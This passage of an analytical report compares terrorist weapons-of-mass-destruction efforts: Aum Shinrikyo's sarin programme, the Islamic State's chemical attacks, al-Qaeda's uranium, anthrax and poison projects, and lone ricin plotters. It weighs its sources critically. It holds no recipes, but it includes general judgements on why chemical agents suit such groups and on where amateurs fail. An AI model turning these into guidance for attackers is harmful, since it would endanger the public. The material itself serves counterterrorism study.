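Leaders also ignored unwelcome advice in the sarin programme. Before an attack in December 1993, Takizawa warned Murai that the vehicle his team was preparing would catch fire. Murai overruled him, and the vehicle caught fire during the attack. The driver was poisoned and survived only because his companions had an antidote with them. More accidents followed at the factory in 1994, and the cult stopped operating it that December. Danzig's team found no sign that any of these accidents made the leaders want to give up.

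### Police who did little, and still mattered

The police were extraordinarily passive by later standards. An Aum Shinrikyo badge found in the murdered lawyer's flat led to no serious investigation for more than five years. After the Matsumoto attack, officers focused on a victim who had weedkiller at home. The cult's status as a religious corporation discouraged interference. Japan also had no law against making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute the cult for making sarin even after they had found traces of it in the soil.

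Yet almost every contact with the authorities set the programmes back. The three arrests in 1990 were over a fraudulent land purchase, not weapons, but the leaders expected a raid and destroyed both programmes, and the court cases then took up their time. Complaints about the smell made the cult move its anthrax work out of Tokyo in 1993. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported the traces of sarin, Nakagawa spent three days without sleep getting rid of the cult's chemicals.

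The planned raid in March drove the cult to attack the subway in a hurry, which it might not otherwise have done that month, but it also led the cult to use an improvised batch of sarin about half as potent as the one it had used in Matsumoto. Danzig's team believes the subway attack would have killed many more people if the cult had kept its purer stock or spread the poor batch better. The low death toll in Tokyo was therefore partly an accident of timing, and analysts read too much into those 13 deaths when they cite them as the most that a rich, scientifically trained group could manage.

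### Why failure did not stop the cult

Five years of failure did not persuade Asahara to give up on weapons of mass destruction. He decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make terrorists waste their time, and he responded by favouring chemicals. The cult abandoned work several times but always came back to it, usually with some improvement. Danzig's team describes this as evolution and says that terrorists need time for trial and error above all. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests that a bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years, so a group has to keep more ambitious projects hidden for longer.

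Nakagawa thought the factory would have worked within a few more years. He had no obvious reason to flatter an organisation that had put him on death row, but his estimate calls for caution because Tsuchiya had a low opinion of his chemistry and the people running the factory had not shown that they could learn to run it. The team compared the risk to Russian roulette, and CNAS (2011) publicised the report with the line "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded."

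Danzig and colleagues also conclude that chemical weapons suit groups like Aum Shinrikyo better than biological ones. Besides the role of practical skill, they point out that more people understand chemical engineering than understand growing organisms in bulk, and that chemicals have legitimate uses, so buying them attracts less attention. Makers can also quickly test whether a chemical is as strong as they intended, whereas living organisms change or die in storage. The last reason seems the most important for Aum, because quick and reliable tests would have exposed Endo's failure whatever his rank.

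The comparison still rests on one good chemist and one virologist working outside his field. Danzig's team accepts that this difference in talent affected the outcome, but thinks the general reasons would have favoured chemistry anyway. Chemical attacks predominate in START's data, which fits this view, but most of them used ordinary industrial chemicals, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to make nerve agents.

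### Chlorine bombs and the hunted network

The Islamic State inherited its interest in chemicals from a Jordanian militant, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) traces this interest to 1999, when Zarqawi ran a training camp in Afghanistan whose members experimented with toxins. After the American invasion in 2001, he moved the work to north-eastern Iraq, where coalition forces captured the site in 2003. In 2004, soldiers found another laboratory linked to his network in Fallujah, and Jordan announced that it had stopped a plot to attack its intelligence headquarters with explosives and a large quantity of mixed chemicals. Zarqawi brought his group into Osama bin Laden's organisation as al-Qaeda in Iraq, and an American airstrike killed him in 2006.

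The chlorine bombs began that October. Strack reports that the chlorine did not make the bombs deadlier, but it frightened people and gave coalition forces a particular reason to hunt the bombers. The attacks ended in 2007 after the arrest of a man Strack describes as a key leader. Strack found no further reports of Sunni jihadists using chemicals until June 2013, when Iraqi forces broke up a five-man cell with three makeshift laboratories.

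Strack sees nearly two decades of experiment leading up to the Islamic State's programme. The ambition did last that long, but the skill was perhaps less continuous, because the network lost sites, leaders or whole cells in 2003, 2004, 2006, 2007 and 2013. Some veterans reappeared in the later programme, so it did not start from nothing. But Danzig's point about trial and error applies only if people survive their errors and stay together, which was rarely true of Zarqawi's successors before 2014.

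### What Mosul added

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. Strack writes that this gave its chemical programme secure territory, laboratory equipment, and nearly unrestricted access to industrial chemicals in the area. For the first year its fighters mostly used chlorine and other captured industrial chemicals in crude bombs. In July 2015 they fired mustard agent, a blistering chemical used in the First World War, at Kurdish forces in Syria. Strack calls the Islamic State the first non-state actor to combine a banned warfare agent it had made itself with projectiles.

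He counts at least 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria, based on news reports and social media, with a peak of eight in April 2016. Many of those reports have no independent confirmation. He rates the Islamic State's skill as low. Its mustard agent was poor, and no public evidence shows that it ever made sarin or another nerve agent. Several of its specialists had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme, but none of those whom the coalition killed or captured had clearly been senior there.

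UNITAD, the United Nations team that gathered evidence of the Islamic State's crimes in Iraq for use in court, credited the programme with much more. In UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, the team leader Paula Silfverstolpe calls it "the most sophisticated programme developed by non-State actors so far". The investigators had found payrolls, job advertisements and orders. The committee that made all the Islamic State's weapons and ammunition, not only the chemical ones, had more than $1 million a month, with extra money for raw materials. More than 1,000 people worked in production, and the group assigned hundreds to the chemical programme. It advertised for scientists and drew recruits from countries including the United States, France, Britain and Belgium.

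According to UNITAD's factsheet, the Islamic State took over the University of Mosul's laboratories, equipment and stores as a centre for its weapons programme. Global Issues' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (2021) reports that the head of UNITAD told the Security Council that small groups of experts, some from abroad, had made the programme more varied and sophisticated. The investigators counted at least eight toxic substances. They found that the group had looked into anthrax, but did not find that it had used any. The Arms Control Association, an American organisation that follows weapons treaties, had called the programme "rudimentary", but it regarded one of UNITAD's findings as new: the Islamic State had tested chemical and biological agents on prisoners, some of whom died.

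Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, approved chemical attacks and bonuses for the soldiers who carried them out. According to the investigators, he personally ordered the bombardment of the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 to cause as many casualties as possible. Two children died and thousands of people were hurt. UNITAD confirmed 13 chemical attacks in Iraq and had reports of 35 more. The total is lower than Strack's because he also counted attacks in Syria and accepted weaker evidence.

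UNITAD's description of the Islamic State's chemical weapons programme as "sophisticated" and Strack's as "rudimentary" can both be fair, because UNITAD was looking at the administration and Strack at the product. The programme had a staff, a budget and a chain of command, and no other terrorist group had built anything like that for chemical weapons. But the weapons themselves were poor, and Aum Shinrikyo had gone further in chemistry by making nerve agents. UNITAD's judgement is also less independent of Strack's than it looks. Parts of its presentation match Strack's 2017 article almost word for word, including the claim to a "first" and the reference to two decades of experiment. UNITAD's new evidence is its documents and witnesses.

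The victim counts are harder to reconcile. UNITAD said in 2021 it had identified more than 3,000 victims. Adding these to even the lowest official figure for the Tokyo subway attack would exceed START's worldwide total of 5,845 injuries. START must have counted far fewer of the Iraqi injuries, perhaps because it could not confirm them from public reports, or because UNITAD's "victims" include people who were exposed or fell ill later. Courts have tested few of these findings. Christian Ritscher, who led UNITAD at the time of the presentation, said he knew of hardly any trial anywhere over a non-state group's use of chemical weapons.

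### What airstrikes and lost ground took away

Even while it held territory, the Islamic State had to hide its weapons programme. Strack reports that its scientists moved into improvised laboratories in Mosul's residential districts to escape bombing. An airstrike in January 2015 killed a chemical engineer who had once worked for Saddam Hussein. In February 2016 American special forces captured Suleiman Daoud al-Bakkar, a leading figure in the programme. During about a month of interrogation, he gave them names and locations that led to further strikes.

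Chemical attacks did not decline immediately. The Islamic State attacked Taza Khurmatu the following month, and Strack's count peaked the month after that. The last recorded chemical attack in Syria was in January 2017, after Iraqi forces had cut Mosul off, and the attacks stopped everywhere when the group lost the city in the middle of the year. There had been no more by October 2017, when Strack wrote, even though the group was fighting for its last strongholds. He infers that it had never built production sites elsewhere. American officials thought it was setting up a new chemical cell further down the Euphrates, but nothing had come of that by then.

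By then the Islamic State also had an easier way to get a similar result. In early 2017 its fighters began dropping small explosives from commercial drones, which made Iraqi soldiers stop and take cover much as gas had done. Drones needed no chemists, and the chemists had become valuable targets. This substitution suggests that the chemicals had been useful mainly for frightening and delaying the enemy. Strack judged that the chemicals killed no more people than ordinary mortars and rockets would have.

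### What still stood in the way

Lack of money was not the main obstacle for either group. Aum Shinrikyo's most expensive project produced nothing, while the sarin that killed people came from a few workers in small laboratories. The Islamic State had a salaried staff, but the mustard agent it fired was low-grade.

Danzig and his colleagues argued that hidden groups fail because they cannot recruit openly. The Islamic State is a partial test of this argument, because it could recruit openly inside its territory. It advertised for scientists, brought in foreigners and took over a university. It was also willing to test its agents on prisoners, so it had ways to learn whether they worked. Its product still fell well short of what Tsuchiya had made by himself. Open recruitment was evidently not enough, at least not in three years and under bombardment.

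There are several possible reasons for the Islamic State's failure, and the evidence doesn't show which are right. Well-qualified chemists may not have wanted to join, or coalition forces may have killed and captured them faster than the group could replace them. The commanders may also have been content with a weapon that made soldiers run, although al-Baghdadi's order for Taza Khurmatu suggests larger aims. Nobody has published interviews with the Islamic State's chemists like those that Danzig's team held in Tokyo, so any explanation of its failure is less certain than the explanation of Aum Shinrikyo's.

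Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State both struggled to get competent specialists into the right jobs and keep them working long enough to learn from their mistakes. Aum had the time, because the police were passive, but it gave authority to the devout and ignored the one man who knew the chemistry. The Islamic State could put hundreds of people on its payroll and had a city where they could work, but its enemies knew where to find its laboratories and could bomb and besiege the city.

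## What did al-Qaeda's programmes achieve, and what ended them?

From 1996 to late 2001, al-Qaeda lived in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country. This made its work easier than that of Aum Shinrikyo, which had to hide from its neighbours, or the Islamic State, which had to hide its laboratories from aircraft. Al-Qaeda also had money, recruits with degrees, and leaders who wanted the most destructive weapons they could get. The American invasion that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 ended the Taliban's protection within weeks. The main writers on the subject agree that al-Qaeda had no usable weapon of mass destruction by then, but disagree about what it would have had a few years later.

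### Where the evidence comes from

Soon after the Taliban fled Kabul in November 2001, journalists took notebooks, videotapes and computer drives from abandoned al-Qaeda houses there, while American forces searched more than 100 sites across Afghanistan. The physicist David Albright reviewed many of the recovered documents, some of them for CNN. His *Al Qaeda’s Nuclear Program* (2002) reports that only a small share concerned weapons of mass destruction. It also warns that any conclusion from these documents is partial, because somebody had burned or removed others before the searchers arrived.

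Other evidence comes from prisoners, whose statements need more care. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a senior al-Qaeda member whom the Americans held from January 2002, told Egyptian interrogators that the group's men had trained with these weapons in Baghdad, but he later retracted this. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks, confirmed details of the nuclear and anthrax work after his capture in 2003. He then withdrew some of them, including points that other prisoners had confirmed, so a retraction does not settle whether the original statement was false. Many other details come from the 2007 memoir of George Tenet, who ran the CIA when these events took place and had an interest in how they were portrayed.

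### The search for uranium

The oldest claim is that al-Qaeda bought uranium in Sudan, its base before Afghanistan, in late 1993 or early 1994. It comes from Jamal al-Fadl, a founding member who defected in 1996 and became a US government informant. He testified at a terrorism trial in New York in February 2001 that al-Qaeda had paid $1.5 million, but he had never seen what was in the container. He thought the uranium was South African because of the writing on the container, and he only heard later that a test in Cyprus had shown it to be genuine.

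Later accounts have dropped these qualifications. In *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, the counterterrorism consultant Sara Harmouch (2025) writes simply that the group paid for uranium and that a test found it genuine. Al-Fadl was an insider speaking under oath, so his testimony is good evidence that al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium, but it is weak evidence of what the group received. Even genuine natural uranium would have had to go through an industrial enrichment plant before it could be used in a bomb. Albright knew of at least two purchases that were swindles, and he thought al-Qaeda might have ended up with natural or slightly enriched uranium. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel in 2026, thinks it very likely bought radioactive waste.

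More dramatic stories also circulated, including one that al-Qaeda had bought finished nuclear warheads from Ukraine in 1998. Salama and Hansell note that Ukrainian officials replied that the last Soviet warheads on their territory had gone to Russia by 1996.

### The Pakistani scientists

Al-Qaeda's most serious nuclear contact was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had run the reactor that produces plutonium for Pakistan's weapons. He told colleagues that the Pakistani bomb belonged to Muslims everywhere and wrote books predicting the apocalypse. His superiors forced him out in 1999 because of his militant views. He then headed the charity Umma Tameer e Nau, whose members included other nuclear scientists and former officers.

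In August 2001 Mahmood and a colleague, Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan. According to the Pakistani officials who later questioned the two scientists, bin Laden told them that an Uzbek militant group had obtained radioactive material for him. They answered that he could not make a nuclear weapon from it. When Mahmood explained how much industry a weapons programme would need, bin Laden asked, "What if I already have it?" Mahmood also drew him a rough sketch of a bomb.

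The scientists described these conversations as academic. Bergen, in a 2010 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, reports that Mahmood failed lie-detector tests about them, though such tests are unreliable. Albright took the contact more seriously than Bergen. He suspected that the two men had passed on classified information, and he pointed out that they could have taught al-Qaeda how to manage a large technical project. His second point deserves weight because Aum Shinrikyo's chemical factory failed partly from a lack of such experience. But al-Qaeda most lacked enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither man had any to give.

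Al-Qaeda also reportedly approached associates of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose network was selling nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and they refused. Umma Tameer e Nau had offered its services to Libya as well, but the head of Libyan intelligence told the CIA that his country would have no dealings with it. Pakistani officers detained Mahmood and many of his associates in October 2001, at the American government's request, and again in November. Late that year Tenet flew to Islamabad to warn Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, about the charity. Musharraf, relying partly on assurances from Khan himself, first replied, "Men in caves can't do this." By the end of the meeting he had agreed to take measures to stop Pakistani scientists from helping al-Qaeda.

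### What the searchers found

The longest nuclear document the journalists recovered was "Superbomb", an Arabic text of more than 25 handwritten pages. CNN found it in the home of Abu Khabab al-Masri, a chemist who led al-Qaeda's research on unconventional weapons. Albright thought parts of it were fairly sophisticated and others remarkably naive. The unknown writer called one of the most difficult methods of enriching uranium "simple", and the document's weapon designs would not have produced a nuclear explosion. Students had copied similar drawings into their notebooks, apparently during a course on ordinary explosives.

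Some readers inside al-Qaeda could tell good information from bad. A reporter for *The Times* of London found an English text on hydrogen bombs in a Kabul house. The text treated invented substances, one of them named after Jupiter, as real elements. Someone had written "This is bullshit" in Arabic and drawn arrows to the names.

American teams took samples at about 100 sites and found no plutonium or highly enriched uranium. One high radiation reading came from armour-piercing ammunition. Albright accepted that al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapon but was less certain that it had no nuclear material, since most of its leaders had escaped and could have taken something small with them. He also noted that the searchers had found no group of nuclear scientists or technicians. Al-Qaeda's best-known specialist, Abdel Aziz al-Masri, was a chemical engineer who had taught himself nuclear physics and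 carried out explosive tests in the desert.

### The anthrax project

Zawahiri, a surgeon, had led a separate Egyptian militant group until it merged with al-Qaeda in 1998. He supervised the biological work and divided it between two men who did not know about each other. In early 1999 he recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government biologist, to buy equipment and set up a laboratory in Kandahar. At about the same time Hambali, the leader of the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, introduced Zawahiri to Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with an American degree. Sufaat was to produce the anthrax bacteria.

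The division protected the project, since neither man could betray the other, but it probably slowed the work, because the man building the laboratory could not learn from the man who would need it. In August 2001 Zawahiri and Hambali inspected the finished laboratory, and Sufaat briefed them for a week on what he described as successful work with a lethal form of the organism. Within four months, Malaysian police had caught Sufaat at the border, and Pakistani officers had arrested Ahmed at home after investigators in Afghanistan found his letters to Zawahiri.

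Al-Qaeda had a laboratory, two trained men and an untested claim of success. Harmouch says only the invasion of Afghanistan stopped the project, but she accepts it had not yet produced an agent fit for a weapon. Salama and Hansell mention reports that several houses in Afghanistan, including one linked to Zawahiri, tested positive for traces of anthrax, but they found that most such reports were uncorroborated. American investigators judged that the equipment they found near Kandahar could support only "a very limited production" of chemical and biological agents. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 had nothing to do with this project. The FBI eventually traced them to a scientist in the American government's laboratories.

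Sufaat's own account is weak evidence, because he was reporting to the man who had hired him and so had reason to claim success, as Endo did at Aum Shinrikyo. No published laboratory analysis shows what Sufaat had made.

Fears that al-Qaeda would restart the work lasted for years. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* lists the signs that worried analysts in 2009, among them a Pakistani police chief's remark that some militants had expertise in "biochemical weapons". That April, al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, by then calling itself the Islamic State of Iraq, announced that its fighters were "in great need" of chemical and biological agents, which suggests that it did not already have such weapons.

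### Poisons in the camps

The chemical programme was the least secret of the three. Salama and Hansell trace bin Laden's interest to Sudan, where parts of the government and army supported a laboratory in Khartoum. American officials came to believe that he had access to the nerve agent VX. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory because it suspected that the factory made VX. Three years later, searchers in Afghanistan found documents about VX and sarin but no stock of either.

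In al-Qaeda's training programme, Abu Khabab taught courses on crude poisons to recruits in the Afghan camps. CNN later broadcast al-Qaeda's videotapes of experiments on dogs, and a trained recruit, Ahmad Rassam, had already described one such experiment in an American court. Journalists searching another camp found stacks of photocopied manuals downloaded from the websites of American right-wing groups. Salama and Hansell concluded that the network had worked only with crude chemicals, and they knew of no discovery of any device for spreading them.

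Al-Qaeda's own staff complained about the quality of the work. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained a 1999 progress report on nerve gas from an al-Qaeda computer. Its writer said relying on people without specialist training had "resulted in a waste of effort and money", and urged the leaders to recruit experts. The writer of a June 1999 memo suggested looking in universities for specialists and for cover. Two years before al-Qaeda lost its base, these writers identified the same problem that defeated Aum Shinrikyo's factory.

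Al-Qaeda's leaders seem to have spent very little on their chemical and biological programme, code-named the "Yogurt Project". Bergen, citing the Norwegian researcher Anne Stenersen, puts its budget at between $2,000 and $4,000. A senior Pakistani official told Albright's sources that al-Qaeda as a whole spent $200 million a year. If both figures are right, the programme received at most 0.002 percent of one year's spending. Even if the official overstated the total tenfold, the share would be at most 0.02 percent. The programme's budget figure may leave out some of the money for Ahmed's laboratory, but such low spending is still hard to reconcile with the leaders' own claim that they regarded these weapons as a religious duty.

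### Public threats and private doubts

Bin Laden's public statements were far more ambitious than his laboratories' work. In May 1998, three days after India tested nuclear weapons, he called on Pakistan's army to prepare a nuclear force for holy war. That year al-Qaeda's ruling council met several times to discuss whether to acquire weapons of mass destruction. According to Salama and Hansell, the hawks argued that the weapons were needed for defence. They expected an American assault on Afghanistan and asked who would protect Muslims if the United States or Israel used such weapons first.

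The same reasoning appears in bin Laden's claim of November 2001 that he already had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". When the journalist, Hamid Mir, asked where the weapons came from, bin Laden told him to move on to the next question. Over tea afterwards, Zawahiri said that anyone with $30 million could buy a suitcase bomb from a disgruntled Russian scientist. Bergen reads both remarks as psychological warfare. The timing supports this reading, since the Taliban were losing the war that month and bin Laden would have had good reason to prove he had the weapons.

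Later statements moved from deterrence towards justifying attack. In 2002 al-Qaeda's spokesman, Sulayman Abu Ghaith, claimed a right to kill four million Americans. In May 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a 26-page fatwa (religious ruling) approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against the United States. He argued that this would be retaliation in kind, citing an estimate that American weapons had killed nearly 10 million Muslims. The Saudi authorities arrested him within days, and he later recanted. Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), treats such arguments as a sign of heightened danger. The fatwa is evidence that some al-Qaeda supporters had decided such attacks were morally justified, but it is not evidence of capability, because it came 18 months after al-Qaeda lost its laboratories.

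There is less evidence of private doubt. Bergen, citing Abu Walid al-Masri's history of the Arab fighters in Afghanistan, writes that some leaders knew their programme was amateurish. Others wanted more, such as the strategist Abu Musab al-Suri, who wrote that al-Qaeda should have used weapons of mass destruction on 11 September. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley, 2005) warns that even the best intelligence agencies find it extremely difficult to get an accurate picture of this side of al-Qaeda. Any claim about what the leadership as a whole believed rests on a few memoirs and memos.

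### What later plots amounted to

After 2001, officials in several countries announced plots by al-Qaeda or its allies that involved CBRN materials. The best-known plots turned out to be smaller than announced or ended early.

| Plot | What officials alleged | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2002 | José Padilla, an American recruit, planned to set off a radiological "dirty bomb" | Prosecutors had dropped this allegation by the time of his trial |
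| New York subway, 2002–03 | A cell from Bahrain scouted the subway for an attack with a crude gas device | Zawahiri called it off in March 2003; the authorities arrested the plotters |
| London, 2003 | A group linked to al-Qaeda possessed the toxin ricin | Laboratory tests found no ricin |
| Saudi Arabia, 2003 | Local leaders negotiated for three supposed Russian nuclear devices | Saudi police broke up the cell; no device came to light |
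| Yemen, 2010–11 | The Yemeni branch plotted to poison food in American hotels and tried to make ricin | No attack followed |

Bergen found in 2010 that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had used such materials since 2001 only in the chlorine bombs in Iraq. He also found that none of the 172 people American prosecutors had charged or convicted in Islamist terrorism cases had used any. Harmouch nevertheless lists the Padilla and London cases as proof that al-Qaeda had moved from experiments towards operations. Neither case supports that well, given what happened in court.

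Mowatt-Larssen reads the small plots differently, separating the nuclear and anthrax weapons that al-Qaeda's leaders pursued themselves from the crude poisons they left to local cells. He thinks the leaders chose weapons for their effect and cared little about how easy they were to get. That fits the report that Zawahiri cancelled the New York attack "for something better". If Mowatt-Larssen is right, the failures of a few amateurs in Europe are weak evidence about Zawahiri's own programme. But his argument also makes the leaders look worse at their chosen task, because they never carried out a better attack.

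### Disrupted, or never close?

Harmouch quotes Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction, describing the programme as "methodical" and "professional". She credits the invasion and two decades of pressure with stopping it. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, thinks American intelligence may have prevented al-Qaeda from getting a Pakistani nuclear weapon. Bergen, by contrast, called the research "strictly an amateur affair" and put the chance of any terrorist group getting a nuclear device in the foreseeable future at close to zero.

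Both sides can cite Albright. In 2002 he judged it virtually impossible that al-Qaeda had acquired a nuclear weapon, and Bergen cites him for that. He also believed that al-Qaeda would probably have got one if it had stayed powerful in Afghanistan for several more years, which is close to what Harmouch argues. These judgements are consistent because the first is about what al-Qaeda had by 2001 and the second is about what it might have acquired with more time.

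Bergen has the better case on the nuclear question. Al-Qaeda could not enrich uranium, sellers had cheated it at least twice, and the professional smugglers it approached refused to deal. Bergen also points out that all the highly enriched uranium known to have been stolen between 1993 and 2006 fell well short of what one simple bomb requires. More years in Afghanistan, which borders a nuclear state with some sympathetic scientists, would have given bin Laden more chances to buy, and Albright's forecast depends on one of those chances succeeding. That was possible, but Albright's "likely" seems too strong.

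The anthrax project is the best evidence that al-Qaeda might have succeeded if it had not been interrupted. The organisation had chosen people with relevant training, the deputy leader was in charge, and the arrests came within months of his inspection. American spies had little success in penetrating any of al-Qaeda's programmes before September 2001, so the project had the secrecy that such work needs. But Endo had failed with far more money and about five years of work. Ahmed and Sufaat worked for two years, which does not seem enough to assume that they would have done better, though they might have.

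Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In 2010 Bergen counted only a nuclear bomb as a true weapon of mass destruction, which made it easier to say that al-Qaeda was nowhere near one. Interests matter too, because Tenet, Morell and Mowatt-Larssen all worked for the CIA, which gets the credit if the programme was dangerous and the agency stopped it. The sceptics wrote after the Iraq war, which officials had justified with false claims about such weapons, and had good reason to distrust similar warnings. Mowatt-Larssen acknowledges this suspicion but says that the intelligence on al-Qaeda came from different and better sources.

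In *Al-Qaeda's Quest for Non-Conventional Weapons, 1996-2006*, Stenersen (2007) argues that a loose global network has little need to innovate, which could help explain the failure without reference to policing or incompetence. If one target becomes too hard to attack, its members can use familiar methods somewhere else. Its scattered cells also need attacks that the public will immediately recognise as al-Qaeda's, and bombs serve that purpose better than an outbreak of illness. This explanation fits the years after 2001, when al-Qaeda was scattered. It is less convincing for the late 1990s, when Zawahiri could give orders to a laboratory and inspect it in person.

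Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute. The first is a published analysis of whatever Sufaat produced. The second is long interviews with him and Ahmed, like the ones Danzig's team held with Aum Shinrikyo's chemist and doctor. The third is internal accounts that show whether the Yogurt Project's tiny budget was typical. Intelligence agencies may already hold some of this evidence, but it is not public.

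### Has the path reopened?

A new safe haven would also test the two readings, and Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda now has several. She cites a 2024 United Nations report of up to eight new training camps in Afghanistan, where the Taliban returned to power in 2021, and says al-Qaeda's affiliates are gaining territory in Yemen, Somalia and the Sahel. In 2023 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said that the United States could no longer collect as much information as it had when its troops were in Afghanistan. According to Harmouch, the intelligence community's annual threat assessment has not mentioned al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction since 2012. She adds that drones, AI and cheap tools for editing and making DNA have lowered the technical barriers.

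Al-Qaeda has also continued to advocate weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 it published a book by Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy leader whom Israel had killed in Iran two years earlier. He urged jihadists to set aside money for weapons research and to place young supporters in leading universities, much as the 1999 memos had. He also claimed that al-Qaeda had made "significant strides" in nuclear research. Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's current de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that only weapons of mass destruction could deter its enemies. Harmouch thinks these claims have some basis because several of the old specialists are free. Abdel Aziz al-Masri is at large in Iran. Sufaat left Malaysian custody in 2019, and the last restrictions on him ended in 2021.

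The statements are evidence of intent, which nobody disputes, but the claim of progress resembles bin Laden's boast in 2001 and deserves the same scepticism until someone supports it. The freed specialists' earlier work also produced no weapon. The recent incidents Harmouch cites are even weaker evidence. In December 2022 British officials found uranium in a shipment of scrap metal at Heathrow, and a former army officer saw al-Qaeda's "fingerprints" on it, but the authorities linked no group to it. Harmouch concedes that direct evidence of work on chemical or biological weapons remains limited.

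The strongest part of her argument is that if American agencies see less than they used to, their silence is poor evidence that nothing is happening. Mowatt-Larssen similarly warned analysts in 2010 not to treat a lack of information as a lack of threat. But this reasoning would hold equally well whether or not al-Qaeda had a laboratory, so it can't show that one exists. START's data, which show no attacks since 2021 outside Ukraine and Russia, offer a partial check, but a database of public reports would also miss a hidden laboratory.

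Sceptics answer mainly that terrorists prefer weapons that work. Bergen's 2026 article cites Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who observe that terrorists usually favour accessible, reliable technology. Bergen also points to the gunman in Orlando who killed 49 people in 2016 without any training from a terrorist group. He still thinks that al-Qaeda's old programmes were weak and the fear of them exaggerated, but he now expects that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways their predecessors could not. He and Harmouch therefore agree more about technology than about al-Qaeda.

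Since 2021 al-Qaeda has had about as long in a friendly Afghanistan as it had before the American invasion. By this point in the first period, Zawahiri had a laboratory in Kandahar and had received a week of briefings from Sufaat. Harmouch identifies no laboratory there today, but far fewer people are now in a position to find one.

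## Why do lone plotters fail, and who are the exceptions?

Zawahiri could pay for a laboratory, staff it and travel to inspect it. People who plot alone, or with one or two helpers, usually have to work at home with whatever they can buy. Many of them choose ricin, a poison found in castor beans. In START's prototype file of criminal cases, every plot with a biological agent involved a toxin, and Binder found that 69 percent of those plots involved ricin.

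### Why ricin attracts amateurs and kills few people

Ricin comes from castor beans, an ordinary crop. According to CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026), industry processes about a million tons of the beans a year, and the poison is part of the waste. A maker does not have to steal anything or keep an organism alive, and instructions circulate online. Ricin's reputation probably owes a good deal to the murder of the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978, but Markov's killer worked for a state's secret service and was targeting only one man.

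A tiny amount of ricin can kill one person, but a larger amount would not necessarily kill a crowd, because each victim has to swallow it, breathe it in or be injected with it. Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that ricin disperses poorly in air and that ricin weapons in terrorists' hands are "almost invariably duds". *German Ricin Bomb Plot Conviction*, from the Investigative Project on Terrorism, an American advocacy group, also treats making ricin as fairly easy and killing many people with it as the difficult part. In CNN's selection of ricin cases from 1978 to March 2025, only Markov died of the poison.

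Officials often describe a seizure by the number of people it could have killed, which assumes that the poison would have reached them all. After German police arrested a ricin maker in Cologne in 2018, experts suggested that his unfinished bomb could have killed 13,500 people, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two*. American prosecutors claimed that the FBI had recovered between 1,000 and 2,000 lethal doses of abrin, a similar toxin, from the flat of a Californian named Ryan Chamberlain. The National Academies quote the judge's finding that the prosecutors "never had any reliable basis" for the claim.

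### Five ricin cases

The table compares five cases, two of them from September 2026. The details of the last three come from police and prosecutors, whose allegations may not be proven at trial.

| Plotter | Training | How far the plot got | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamel Bourgass, Britain, 2003 | No scientific training on record | A recipe and raw material, but no ricin | A counterterrorism operation against a suspected al-Qaeda cell |
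| Sief Allah Hammami, Cologne, 2018 | No scientific training on record; advice from online contacts | A small amount of ricin and parts for a bomb | A public tip-off and a foreign agency's warning about his online shopping |
| Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, India, 2025 | A medical degree from China | Two stages short of ricin, according to police | Police stopped his car and found pistols |
| Joseph Sheppard, Michigan, 2026 | Unknown | Ricin in a flat; a hospital treated one person for symptoms | A report of possible exposure |
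| Brandon Baxter, Ohio, 2026 | Unknown; an earlier conviction for a bomb plot | Ricin in his home, with no known target | A neighbour's emergency call, then his own remarks to an officer |

The British case ended with only one defendant convicted over the plot, Bourgass, who had a poison recipe. Florian Flade, a German journalist writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, reports that Bourgass received 17 years for conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives. He was already serving life for stabbing a detective to death during his arrest. Juries acquitted the other defendants or prosecutors abandoned their trials.

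Hammami got further. He had tried twice in 2017 to travel from Germany to Syria, but Turkey stopped him both times. German prosecutors alleged that two people linked to the Islamic State then advised him over Telegram, a messaging service, one on ricin and the other on explosives. Flade called the case the first in which a jihadist in the West had successfully made ricin, though he was writing before the trial. He credits a British intelligence agency with noticing the purchases. *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of 'More Sophisticated' IS-inspired Attacks* (Jokinen, 2018) credits an American one and adds that a caller to a public hotline had already alerted the German authorities to Hammami.

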